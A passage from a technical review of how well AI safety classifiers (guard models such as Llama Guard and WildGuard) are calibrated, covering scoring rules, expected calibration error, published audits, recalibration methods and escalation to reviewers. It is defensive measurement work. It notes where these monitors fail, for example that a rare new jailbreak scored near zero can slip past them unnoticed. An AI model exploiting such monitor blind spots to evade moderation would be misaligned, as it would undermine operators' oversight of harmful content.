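The Brier score also has a meaning in terms of blocking decisions. Take a system without reviewers that blocks at or above a threshold $t$. This is the best threshold when the costs of a wrong block and a miss are in the ratio $t$ to $1-t$, so let a wrong block cost $t$ and a miss $1-t$. The system misses a harmful item with score $s$ at every threshold above $s$, and it blocks a harmless one at every threshold up to $s$. The average costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1 are therefore

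$$
\text{harmful: } \int_s^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-s)^2}{2}, \qquad \text{harmless: } \int_0^s t\,dt = \frac{s^2}{2}.
$$

Both are half the Brier penalty, so the Brier score is twice the cost-weighted loss averaged over all thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to argue for proper scoring rules. Its main theorem leaves out the factor of two, but the proof in the appendix includes it.

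The identity also reveals a weakness, because half of the thresholds in the average lie above 0.5. Those thresholds apply only when a wrong block is worse than a miss, and hardly any operator of a safety classifier believes that it is. With the costs of the running example, the threshold without a reviewer is 0.048, and thresholds below 0.05 make up only a twentieth of the average.

### Weighting the thresholds that matter

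The remedy is to put a weight $w(t)$ on each threshold before averaging:

$$
\text{harmful: } \int_s^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{harmless: } \int_0^s t\,w(t)\,dt.
$$

Any non-negative weight gives a proper scoring rule, and the rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds carries some weight. Gneiting and Raftery credit this result to Mark Schervish. A constant weight gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. The weight $1/(t(1-t))$ gives the logarithmic score, which therefore weights thresholds near 0 and 1 most heavily.

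Flores and colleagues propose a simple version for an operator who knows only a plausible range of thresholds, from $a$ to $b$. Move every score below $a$ up to $a$ and every score above $b$ down to $b$, and compute the Brier score. Then do the same with the true labels in place of the scores, and subtract. With the factor of two restored, the average loss over the range is

$$
\frac{\text{Brier(clipped scores)} - \text{Brier(clipped labels)}}{2(b-a)}.
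$$

If the harm is grave and a miss is 49 to 499 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold lies between 0.002 and 0.02. The average loss over this range is 0.0099 for A, 0.0099 for B and 0.0200 for C. C's loss is about twice A's, even though its ordinary Brier score is much better. A and B score every item above 0.02, so the system blocks everything and B's better ranking doesn't reduce its loss. C scores 20 harmful items at 0.001, so the system allows them.

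Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in data on breast cancer risk, where guidelines disagree about whether to offer preventive treatment at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They tuned one model for decisions at 2%. Its overall Brier score was much worse than the other models' (0.0415 against 0.0263), but between 1.66% and 3% it was the best of the four, with a clipped score of 0.000545 against 0.000662.

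The clipped score is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats all classifier scores below $a$ alike. It therefore gives no evidence about that region to an operator who later lowers the threshold below $a$.

With a reviewer and known costs, the previous section's average cost per item is a proper scoring rule, so no integral is needed. It gives a weight of 100 to the threshold between allowing and reviewing (0.02) and a weight of 5 to the threshold between reviewing and blocking (0.6). It ranked B first and C last. This average is the number closest to what the operator cares about, but it holds only for those costs.

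### Expected calibration error and its faults

Machine-learning papers mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. It uses the classifier's confidence in its own label, which is $s$ for a flagged item and $1-s$ for one it lets through. The analyst sorts the items into $M$ bins by confidence, usually of equal width, and computes

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|,
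$$

where $n_m$ is the number of items in bin $m$ and the other two terms are averages within the bin. Liu and colleagues used this formula in their audit of nine guard models, all of which had an average ECE above 10%.

ECE is easy to interpret, since 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. But it doesn't measure ranking. A and B both have an ECE of zero and C has 0.038, so the classifier that catches nothing has a better ECE than C, which catches 80 of 100 harmful items. Among the five real models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B has both the lowest ECE, 0.127, and the highest miss rate.

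The result also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of the low-scoring items have a score of 0.01 and half have 0.09, and 5% of each half are harmful. A bin covering scores from 0 to 0.1 then has an average score of 0.05 and 5% harmful items, so its gap is zero. This hides the error at 0.01, which had such serious consequences in the previous section. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but they hold fewer items, which causes another problem.

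Chance alone makes the observed frequency in a bin differ from the true one. Because the formula takes absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a positive ECE. Take ten equally common scores, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, all of them correct, and bin by score:

| Labelled items | Items per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier |
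|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.022 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.007 |

With 100 bins and 200 items, the expected ECE rises to about 0.23. Hu pooled seven benchmarks of about 200 items each to reduce this bias, and checked that bins with equal numbers of items gave the same model ranking. An analyst can also estimate the bias by repeatedly drawing artificial labels, using the scores as probabilities, and recomputing the ECE. The average of these ECEs estimates what a calibrated classifier would get on the same sample.

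Finally, errors in the two labels can cancel when the ECE bins items by confidence. For example, a classifier might score half of its items 0.9 and the other half 0.1, when 80% of the first half and none of the second are harmful. Every score is then 0.1 too high. But the confidence is 0.9 for every item, and the accuracy is 90% overall (80% on flagged items and 100% on the rest), so the ECE is zero. Binning by score gives the correct value of 0.1.

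Hu computes ECE separately for truly harmful and truly harmless items instead of pooling them. For Llama-3.1-8B the results are 0.030 and 0.730. This split exposes a model that flags nearly everything, but it doesn't test calibration. Classifier B, which is perfectly calibrated, would get 0.36 on harmful items and 0.04 on harmless ones, because every miss counts as a confident error. Splitting by the classifier's own label, flagged or let through, avoids this, and a calibrated classifier gets zero in both groups apart from chance.

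### Calibration measures built around decisions

Several recent papers try to replace ECE with a measure that an operator can both estimate and act on. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure actionable if a low value guarantees that people lose little by trusting the scores, and testable if a finite sample is enough to estimate it. They find that ECE is actionable but in many practical cases not testable.

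Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, explain why the two requirements conflict. They start from the calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could gain by correcting the actions they based on the scores, in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. Without bins, this loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. For C, that is a wide range, from 0.0015 to 0.076.

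This loss is impossible to estimate when every item has its own score. The sample then has only one outcome for each score, so the best action in hindsight is whichever one suited that outcome. Bairaktari and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores spread between 1/3 and 2/3. Its true loss is zero, but the loss computed on a sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample.

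The cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues checks calibration over whole intervals of scores, which makes it easy to estimate, but its full guarantee covers only corrections that keep the scores in the same order. Bairaktari and colleagues keep the guarantee for all corrections but ask the user to round the scores to a grid before acting on them. Their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, also determines how fine the grid should be. Its estimation error shrinks almost in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labelled items, compared with $1/n^{1/3}$ for binned ECE. Halving the error thus takes roughly four times as much data, compared with eight times for binned ECE. In their experiments, the cutoff error stopped tracking the real decision loss when the best correction changed the order of the scores, while the new measure kept tracking it. *A Ranking Approach for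 Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes rankECE and argues that it too meets both requirements.

These measures suit a vendor that sells scores to customers whose costs it doesn't know. An operator that knows its costs faces only one decision problem, so a guarantee that covers every decision problem is loose. Suppose a miss costs 100 and a review costs 2. A guaranteed loss of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 then still allows a loss of 1 per item, which is half the cost of a review.

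### Why AUROC cannot show miscalibration

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A and 0.889 for both B and C. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it, even though the existing thresholds would no longer work.

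*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) compares two models and shows that the better choice depends on how the user sets the threshold. Model A (unrelated to the classifier A above) has an AUROC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, and model B has 0.67 and 0.24. If the user trusts the scores and sets the threshold from the costs, model A has the higher expected loss, 0.328 against 0.231, even though it ranks items better. If the user ignores the values of the scores and flags a chosen share of the items, model A has the lower expected loss, 0.188 against 0.248. AUROC is therefore useful to a team that reviews the top 400 items each day whatever their scores, but it is a poor guide for an operator who blocks at 0.6 and allows at 0.02.

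### When harm is rare

At 1% prevalence, assigning every item a score of 0.01 gives a Brier score of 0.0099 and an ECE of zero. Assigning every item a score of zero gives a Brier score of 0.0100. Both Brier scores are much better than B's 0.0356 in the running example, although neither forecast contains any information about individual items.

Suppose B keeps its miss rate and false-alarm rate at 1% prevalence. If the operator corrects its scores as the previous section described, its Brier score is 0.0079, only 0.0020 better than the constant forecast. Without the correction, its Brier score is 0.0168, which is worse than the constant forecast, which needs no classifier. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the constant forecast's score on the same data, which is 0.25 on a balanced benchmark, 0.09 at 10% prevalence and 0.0099 at 1%.

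Meteorologists often report the improvement over the baseline as a share of the baseline's score, called a skill score. B's skill score is 21% at 1% prevalence with corrected scores. A share is easier to read, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, this problem shrinks as the sample grows.

Rescaling does not help with a small group of dangerous items. Suppose a new jailbreak accounts for one item in 10,000 and the classifier scores every instance near zero. At a million items a day, 100 attacks get through. The Brier score rises by at most 0.0001, far below the sampling error of most tests, and ECE rises by no more than that. The logarithmic score rises more, by about 0.0007 if the scores are 0.001, but that is also easy to overlook. An average over all traffic cannot reveal such a failure, so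 the operator has to label low-scoring items and count the harmful ones.

### What to report

The labelled items should be a random sample of live traffic that nobody has used to train the classifier, recalibrate it or set its thresholds. Labelling extra items near the thresholds saves effort, provided the analyst weights them by how often each score occurs in traffic. Benchmark results belong in a separate table with their own prevalence. On such data, a useful report gives:

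- the prevalence, the Brier score of the constant forecast, and the classifier's Brier score with its calibration and resolution terms;
- the logarithmic score, and the limit at which the analyst cut off scores near 0 and 1;
- the average cost at the operator's own thresholds, or the clipped Brier score over a range if the costs are uncertain;
- the number of items and of harmful items in narrow score bands on either side of each threshold, with exact binomial intervals (to show with 95% confidence that less than 2% of a band is harmful takes 149 labelled items with no harmful one among them);
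- the miss rate and false-alarm rate at each threshold, also with exact binomial intervals, and AUROC as a measure of ranking only;
- ECE, if readers expect it, binned by score, with the number of bins and the value that a calibrated classifier would get by chance.

The analyst can compute 95% intervals for the averages by repeatedly redrawing the items with replacement and recalculating. Hu did this 2,000 times. If many items come from the same conversation or jailbreak template, the analyst should redraw whole conversations or templates, because a thousand variants of one attack provide much less evidence than a thousand different attacks.

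## How well calibrated guard models are, and how to recalibrate them

Most guard models are consistently overconfident in published tests. Their average ECE is mostly between 10% and 25%, and it is higher on jailbreaks and on text formats absent from the model's training data. An operator with a few hundred labelled items from its own traffic can remove much of this error with a simple recalibration formula, but the formula works much less well on data unlike those used to fit it. Part of the measured error comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful, and no formula can remove that part.

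### The first large audit

In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on twelve public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28% on both tasks. Six of the nine models were overconfident, and Llama Guard and WildGuard gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence.

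Much of this overconfidence was in "safe" answers. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of the harmless prompts and missed 35% of the harmful ones. An operator who allows everything with a harm score below a low threshold risks letting through harmful prompts that the model confidently labels safe.

Calibration was worse on jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3's ECE on prompts rose from an average of 16.1% to 46.2% on a set of attacks from the HarmBench project. On the same set, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues rightly warn that a model can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. But overconfidence cannot explain most of WildGuard's ECE, because it can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, and an F1 score of 92.8% means an error rate of at most 13.4%. If the reported F1 score and ECE are both right, at least 21 of the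 35 points come from correct answers given with too little confidence.

The ECE also depended on which model had written the response. For the original Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. For WildGuard, it ranged from 9.2% (Qwen) to 37.3% (Koala). Liu and colleagues suspect that guard models trained on one model's responses generalise poorly to those of other models. But each group had only 33 to 69 responses. With 45 responses, a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 3% by chance if all its confidences were near 0.95, and about 13% if they were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The highest and lowest ECEs are too far apart to be chance, but the order of the models in between is unreliable.

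One reason guard models score responses badly is that their scores partly reflect whether the prompt is safe. Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space, which is harmless whatever the user asked. Llama Guard 3 gave the space an average 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones.

### General-purpose models on identical items

Many operators use an ordinary LLM as the classifier. Hu ran six such LLMs on the balanced set of seven benchmarks described earlier and compared two measures of confidence, the token probability of the chosen answer and the model's own rating from 1 to 10.

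| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (not ranked) | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.088 |

OLMo has the lowest ECE of the ranked models, despite its many misses, because its confidence is lower. It is right 68% of the time, and its average confidence must be around 80%. Gemma is right 83% of the time, but its average confidence is about 99%.

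Stated confidence had lower ECE than token probabilities for all six models, but it is too coarse for low thresholds. Calling an item harmless with confidence 9 gives it a score of 0.1, and confidence 10 gives it a score of 0, so no answer can produce a score of 0.02. Token probabilities were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for escalation.

Hu compared these models with four dedicated guards, leaving out a benchmark of moral judgements that the guards were not built for:

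| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General-purpose average | 33% | 18% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 |

The guards are better calibrated and raise fewer false alarms, but two of them miss far more harmful content. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it lets through much that the benchmarks count as harmful. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlap with two of the benchmarks. Without the overlapping cases, the guards' average ECE is 0.13, still well below 0.205.

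The results also depend on the wording of the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the rate fell to 33%, and rewording the policy gave a rate of 49%. A recalibration therefore applies only to the exact instruction it was done with, and an operator who edits the policy text has to repeat it.

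All the ranked models and dedicated guards date from 2023 to early 2025, as do the nine in the 2024 audit, so their results are weak evidence of how well calibrated a current frontier model would be as a moderator. Hu included the newer gpt-5.4-mini but could not compute its ECE because its token probabilities are hidden.

### Scoring the text instead of the verdict

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed what the guard model predicts. Instead of reading the text and predicting the label, their model, LLaDA-Guard, is given the label and predicts the text. It hides some of the words, assumes that the label is "unsafe", and measures how well it can fill in the gaps. Then it does the same under the label "safe". The difference is

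$$
d = \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}),
$$

and the score is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. By default the model uses three random sets of hidden words per label, so each score takes six passes through the network instead of one. The formula assumes that half of all items are harmful, so live traffic needs the prevalence correction described earlier.

Across seven benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average on all three calibration measures:

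| Model | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 0.127 | 1.687 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.113 | 0.483 |

LLaDA-Guard's overall ECE is only slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's, and other models beat it on individual benchmarks. On OpenAI's moderation set, for example, its ECE is 0.160 and Llama Guard 3's is 0.071. Its lead in the logarithmic score is much clearer, which suggests that it makes fewer confident mistakes. Lek and colleagues also measure confident mistakes directly, as the share of all items that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Both this share and ECE are low for LLaDA-Guard and substantially higher for Qwen3Guard. The share is more useful than ECE to an operator who acts automatically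 on extreme scores, but splitting it into misses and false alarms would make it more useful still.

Scoring the text may reduce overconfidence because a model that has to predict the hidden words must account for the whole text, so one phrase has less influence. A model trained to output one word can rely on a telling phrase, such as "credit card details", and ignore the rest. Lek and colleagues revealed XSTest prompts a tenth at a time and found that ordinary guards' scores often jumped to near-certainty when a suspicious fragment appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score changed more gradually. They also attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and by 6 for LLaDA-Guard.

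This does not prove that the new objective caused the better calibration. Adding up evidence over many words can itself produce extreme scores. LLaDA-Guard also differs from the other guards in its base model and training data, and its training directly minimizes the logarithmic score. Lek and colleagues compared the two ways of scoring with the same weights, but for that test they reported only measures of classification accuracy, not calibration.

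### When the labels follow another policy

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on some of the same benchmarks and found it much better calibrated:

| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat ECE | OpenAI moderation F1 | OpenAI moderation ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lek and colleagues | 64.4 | 15.5% | 66.1 | 28.8% |
| Pham and colleagues | 74.7 | 6.3% | 78.8 | 4.5% |

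Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label probably explains the difference. Lek and colleagues used the strict mode, which counts controversial items as unsafe. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on another guard model, gives F1 scores for both modes on these benchmarks. Pham and colleagues' scores are close to its loose-mode scores (76.5 and 77.5), and Lek and colleagues' scores are nearer its strict-mode scores (58.9 and 65.8).

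If so, up to 24 points of ECE came from a choice of policy. A model can correctly assign a high probability to a remark being controversial and still get a large calibration error on a benchmark whose labellers would have allowed the remark. Operators therefore cannot use a public benchmark to measure how well calibrated a guard is for their own policy. They need labels that follow that policy, and they can use the same labels to recalibrate the scores.

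### Temperature scaling

The most common repair divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$
\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.
$$

A temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them toward 0 or 1. To choose the temperature, the operator tries different values on labelled items not used in training and keeps the one with the lowest average logarithmic score.

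Classifier C from the running example gives 100 items a score of 0.99, of which 80 are harmful, and 900 items a score of 0.001, of which 20 are harmful:

| Temperature | High score becomes | Low score becomes | Logarithmic score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (no change) | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.232 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.010 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.031 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.091 | 0.182 |

The best temperature, 1.99, cuts C's ECE from 0.038 to 0.018. With the earlier thresholds of 0.02 and 0.6, the system sends the low group to review instead of allowing it, and the total cost falls from 2,100 to 1,900, the same as for the perfectly calibrated classifier B.

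Temperature scaling never changes a label at a threshold of 0.5. As Pinneri and Louizos (2025) show in *Guarding the Meaning*, a score is at least 0.5 when its log-odds are at least zero, and dividing the log-odds by a positive number does not change their sign. The miss rate and false-alarm rate at 0.5 therefore stay the same. AUROC does too, because the order of the scores does not change. Temperature scaling helps only an operator who acts on the values of the scores, for example through thresholds derived from costs.

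Under good conditions, temperature scaling greatly reduces calibration error. Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the pooled items, about 700, and measured ECE on the other half. The average ECE over 20 random splits fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Gemma, it fell from 0.169 to 0.037. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The gain mostly disappears when the fitting data differ from the traffic. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest's 450 prompts and applied them to the other benchmarks. Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They then fitted new temperatures on only 100 items from the WildGuardMix training set and tested them on that benchmark's test set:

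| ECE on WildGuardMix | Uncorrected | Fitted on XSTest | Fitted on 100 similar items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

A hundred similar items were worth more than 450 different ones, but the errors that remained were still large.

A hundred items may also be too few, because the fitted temperature depends heavily on rare confident mistakes. In C's case, 2% of all items are harmful but have a score of 0.001, and a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the best temperature is about 1.5, the low group's score becomes 0.011, and the system still allows 20 harmful items. An operator should therefore check how many low-scoring harmful items are in the sample, as well as its total size. If harm is too rare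 for a random sample to contain enough of these items, the operator can fit the temperature on data with extra harmful items and then correct for prevalence.

### Biased scores and other shapes of error

A single temperature cannot correct a classifier that over-predicts one label. Llama-3.1-8B flags so many harmless items that only about 52% of its flags are correct on Hu's balanced data. Temperature scaling can at best flatten nearly all its scores toward 0.5, and its ECE after fitting is still 0.118, the highest of the six. C has a milder form of this problem. Its high group needs a temperature of 3.3 and its low group needs 1.8, so a single temperature of 1.99 leaves the score of 0.91 too high.

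Adding a constant solves this. The operator fits two numbers, a slope and an intercept, by ordinary logistic regression on the log-odds, a method known as Platt scaling:

$$
\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.
$$

For C, $a = 0.45$ and $b = -0.68$ give exactly 0.8 and 0.022. The scores still keep their order as long as $a$ is positive, but labels can change. With these values, an item that scored between 0.5 and 0.82 drops below 0.5. Fitting $b$ as well takes somewhat more data, and $b$ absorbs the prevalence of the fitting sample, so it is no longer correct when prevalence changes.

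Guard models should be recalibrated separately for prompts and responses. *YuFeng-XGuard* used a confidence threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses in all its tests, which suggests that the same confidence score means different things on the two tasks.

Isotonic regression drops the assumption that the error follows a formula. It assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability of harm. The operator sorts the labelled items by score and looks for neighbouring groups in the wrong order. Wherever the higher-scoring group contains a smaller share of harmful items, the two merge and take their common average. This repeats until no such pair is left. Suppose each group below holds 100 items:

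| Original score | Harmful items | After isotonic regression |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 0.70 |

The result is the non-decreasing function with the lowest Brier score on the sample. It can correct any distortion that keeps the order of the scores, including one that is severe for low scores and absent for high ones. It creates ties, as at 0.09, and so loses some of the original ranking.

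Isotonic regression needs more data because it estimates each step only from the items in that step. If the lowest step contains 100 items and none is harmful, the method sets their score to zero, although a true rate of 2% would produce such a sample 13% of the time. This mistake affects the low scores that the system uses to decide what to allow without review. A step near the 0.02 threshold needs at least 149 items, like any score band there, so isotonic regression needs a sample of a thousand or more even if the operator draws extra items near the thresholds. With fewer, Platt scaling is the better choice. An operator can also replace the zero with the upper end of a binomial interval. Of the methods that need labelled data, Liu and colleagues tested only temperature scaling, so their audit does not show how much isotonic regression would have improved calibration.

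### Repairs that need no labels

Contextual calibration tries to measure a model's bias by giving it an empty input. When Liu and colleagues entered a single space as the prompt, Llama Guard 2 gave it a 98.9% probability of being safe and WildGuard 99.5%. The method treats this as a prejudice in favour of "safe". It divides each label's probability by the probability that the label got on the empty input, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For Llama Guard 2, a score of 0.10 becomes

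$$
\frac{0.10/0.011}{0.10/0.011 + 0.90/0.989} \approx 0.91.
$$

Unlike temperature scaling, this change can turn an allowed item into a blocked one. Liu and colleagues recommend the method for prompts when no labelled data are available. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six models, each by less than three percentage points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses it often made calibration much worse, for example raising MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%.

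The gains also seem to depend on how much of each benchmark is harmful. On two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% or less. On ToxicChat, where 13% of the prompts are harmful, it raised the ECE from 19.8% to 39.0%. Raising every harm score helps when every prompt is harmful, but it would probably worsen calibration on live traffic, which is mostly harmless. The method treats a guard's "safe" score on an empty message as bias. An empty message is safe, so a guard that scores it that way need not be biased.

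Batch calibration uses the model's average probability for each label on a batch of unlabelled traffic in place of its probabilities on the empty input. It treats any imbalance between the two averages as bias. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the imbalance comes from the traffic, and removing it inflates the harm scores. On the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, removing it lowered the scores instead, and WildGuard's ECE rose from 6.3% to 30.6%.

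### Training the model to be calibrated

An operator or vendor with access to the weights can also change the model itself. This is most useful for new formats, where a correction fitted on old data fails. Pham and colleagues tested public guards on records of AI agents' actions and on custom policies, and every guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks.

Their remedy, UniGuard, starts from 1,000 labelled safety cases. An LLM rewrites each case in other formats, such as a conversation or the log of an agent using tools, which gives about 8,500 training texts. For each text, training compares the model's confidence $c$ with $r$, the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case. The penalty is

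$$
0.2\,\max(0,\;c-r-0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\;r-c-0.05)^2.
$$

If the model is 95% confident on one version but gives the correct label only 60% probability on the others, the penalty is 0.018. If the numbers are reversed, it is 0.009. Pham and colleagues penalize overconfidence twice as heavily because they consider it more dangerous than unnecessary escalation.

The original Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an average ECE of 43% across the three benchmarks. The trained model had an average ECE of 30% without the penalty and 8% with it. Pham and colleagues also tried other methods in place of the penalty. ECE was 18% with temperature scaling, 15% with contextual calibration, and 10% with Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature for each task. Calibration hardly changed on ordinary prompts and responses.

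The penalty builds caution into the probability itself, so an operator who sets thresholds from the consequences of each decision adds caution a second time. Suppose $r$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 for a certain type of item. The penalty alone is then lowest at a confidence of about 0.68, below the average of 0.75. The penalty also treats overconfidence in "safe" and in "unsafe" alike, although a miss is usually far worse than a false alarm. An operator who uses such a model should still check its scores against labelled traffic.

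Pinneri and Louizos train guard models, without human labels, to give paraphrases of the same response nearly the same score. They found that a guard model gave a 2% probability of harm to the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 59% to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". In their method, a small LLM paraphrases responses and discards rewordings that change the meaning. They then train the guard to move its scores for all versions of a response toward a common target. Using a plain average as the target made the models too lenient, so when a few paraphrases look unusually safe, they set the target closer to the main cluster of scores.

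The effect on calibration varied by model. These are ECEs on the BeaverTails benchmark:

| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 40%, but the largest in the tables is about 35%. Training alone made both sizes of Granite Guardian worse. Combining the two repairs worked best for all three models above. Temperature scaling could probably have helped more, because several fitted temperatures are exactly 5.0, which looks like the upper limit of the search.

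The method depends on the paraphrases keeping the original meaning. In a test against human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs that the filtering model accepted were close enough in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but kept only 7% of the genuine paraphrases. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction. Training on such pairs teaches the guard to ignore differences that may matter. The training itself uses no labels, but setting the temperature that completes the repair requires them.

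### When the API hides the probabilities

Temperature scaling and contextual calibration both adjust a model's output probabilities, which many hosted models do not provide. Pham and colleagues had to leave out the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for this reason. The calibration of such models can't be measured in the usual way, but an operator can still assign calibrated probabilities to their verdicts.

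The simplest method is to label random samples of flagged and passed items, then use the share of harmful items in each group as that group's score. For classifier C's verdicts, this gives 0.8 and 0.022, the same scores as classifier B. The operator gains calibration but can no longer rank items within a group. The estimate may also be too rough for a low threshold. If 20 of 900 sampled items are harmful, the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 3.4%, so 900 labels are too few to tell whether the group's true rate is above 0.02.

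The operator can divide the groups further by the confidence the model states. The operator then looks up how often items with the same verdict and the same stated number turned out to be harmful, and ignores what the number was supposed to mean. Numbers that rarely occur have to be combined with others in one group. Asking the model several times and counting the votes also gives a score, but it multiplies the compute needed. In Hu's tests with five answers, this score was worse than stated confidence at telling errors from correct answers for most models.

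If neither signal separates the items well enough, the operator can run a small open guard model next to the proprietary one. A logistic regression then combines the proprietary model's verdict and the open model's log-odds into one probability per item. The regression has three parameters, so a few hundred labelled items can be enough to fit it, provided they include several dozen harmful ones that the proprietary model passed. The operator has to refit it whenever the provider changes the proprietary model.

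## Choosing which cases to escalate

An operator with calibrated scores and known costs can calculate which items to review. Many operators lack one or the other, have a fixed number of reviewers, or escalate to a second model that is often wrong itself. Operators usually escalate the items on which the classifier is least confident. This works if most of the classifier's mistakes are among its less confident answers and the reviewer or second model is about equally reliable on every item. It cannot catch mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence.

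### The risk–coverage curve

A selective classifier is a classifier that may decline to decide. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define it as a pair: a classifier $h$ and a function $g$ that gives each item a confidence. With a threshold $\tau$, the system follows the rule

$$
\text{output for } x = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau, \\ \text{escalate} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
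$$

Coverage is the share of items with $g(x) \ge \tau$, which the classifier decides by itself. Selective risk is its error rate on those items.

Suppose a classifier flags every item whose score $s$ is at least 0.5, and its confidence is the larger of $s$ and $1-s$. The table lists ten items in decreasing order of confidence. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the system decides that item and all those above it, and escalates the rest.

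| Item | Score | Confidence | Decision | Truth | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Allow | Harmless | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Flag | Harmful | 20% | 0% |
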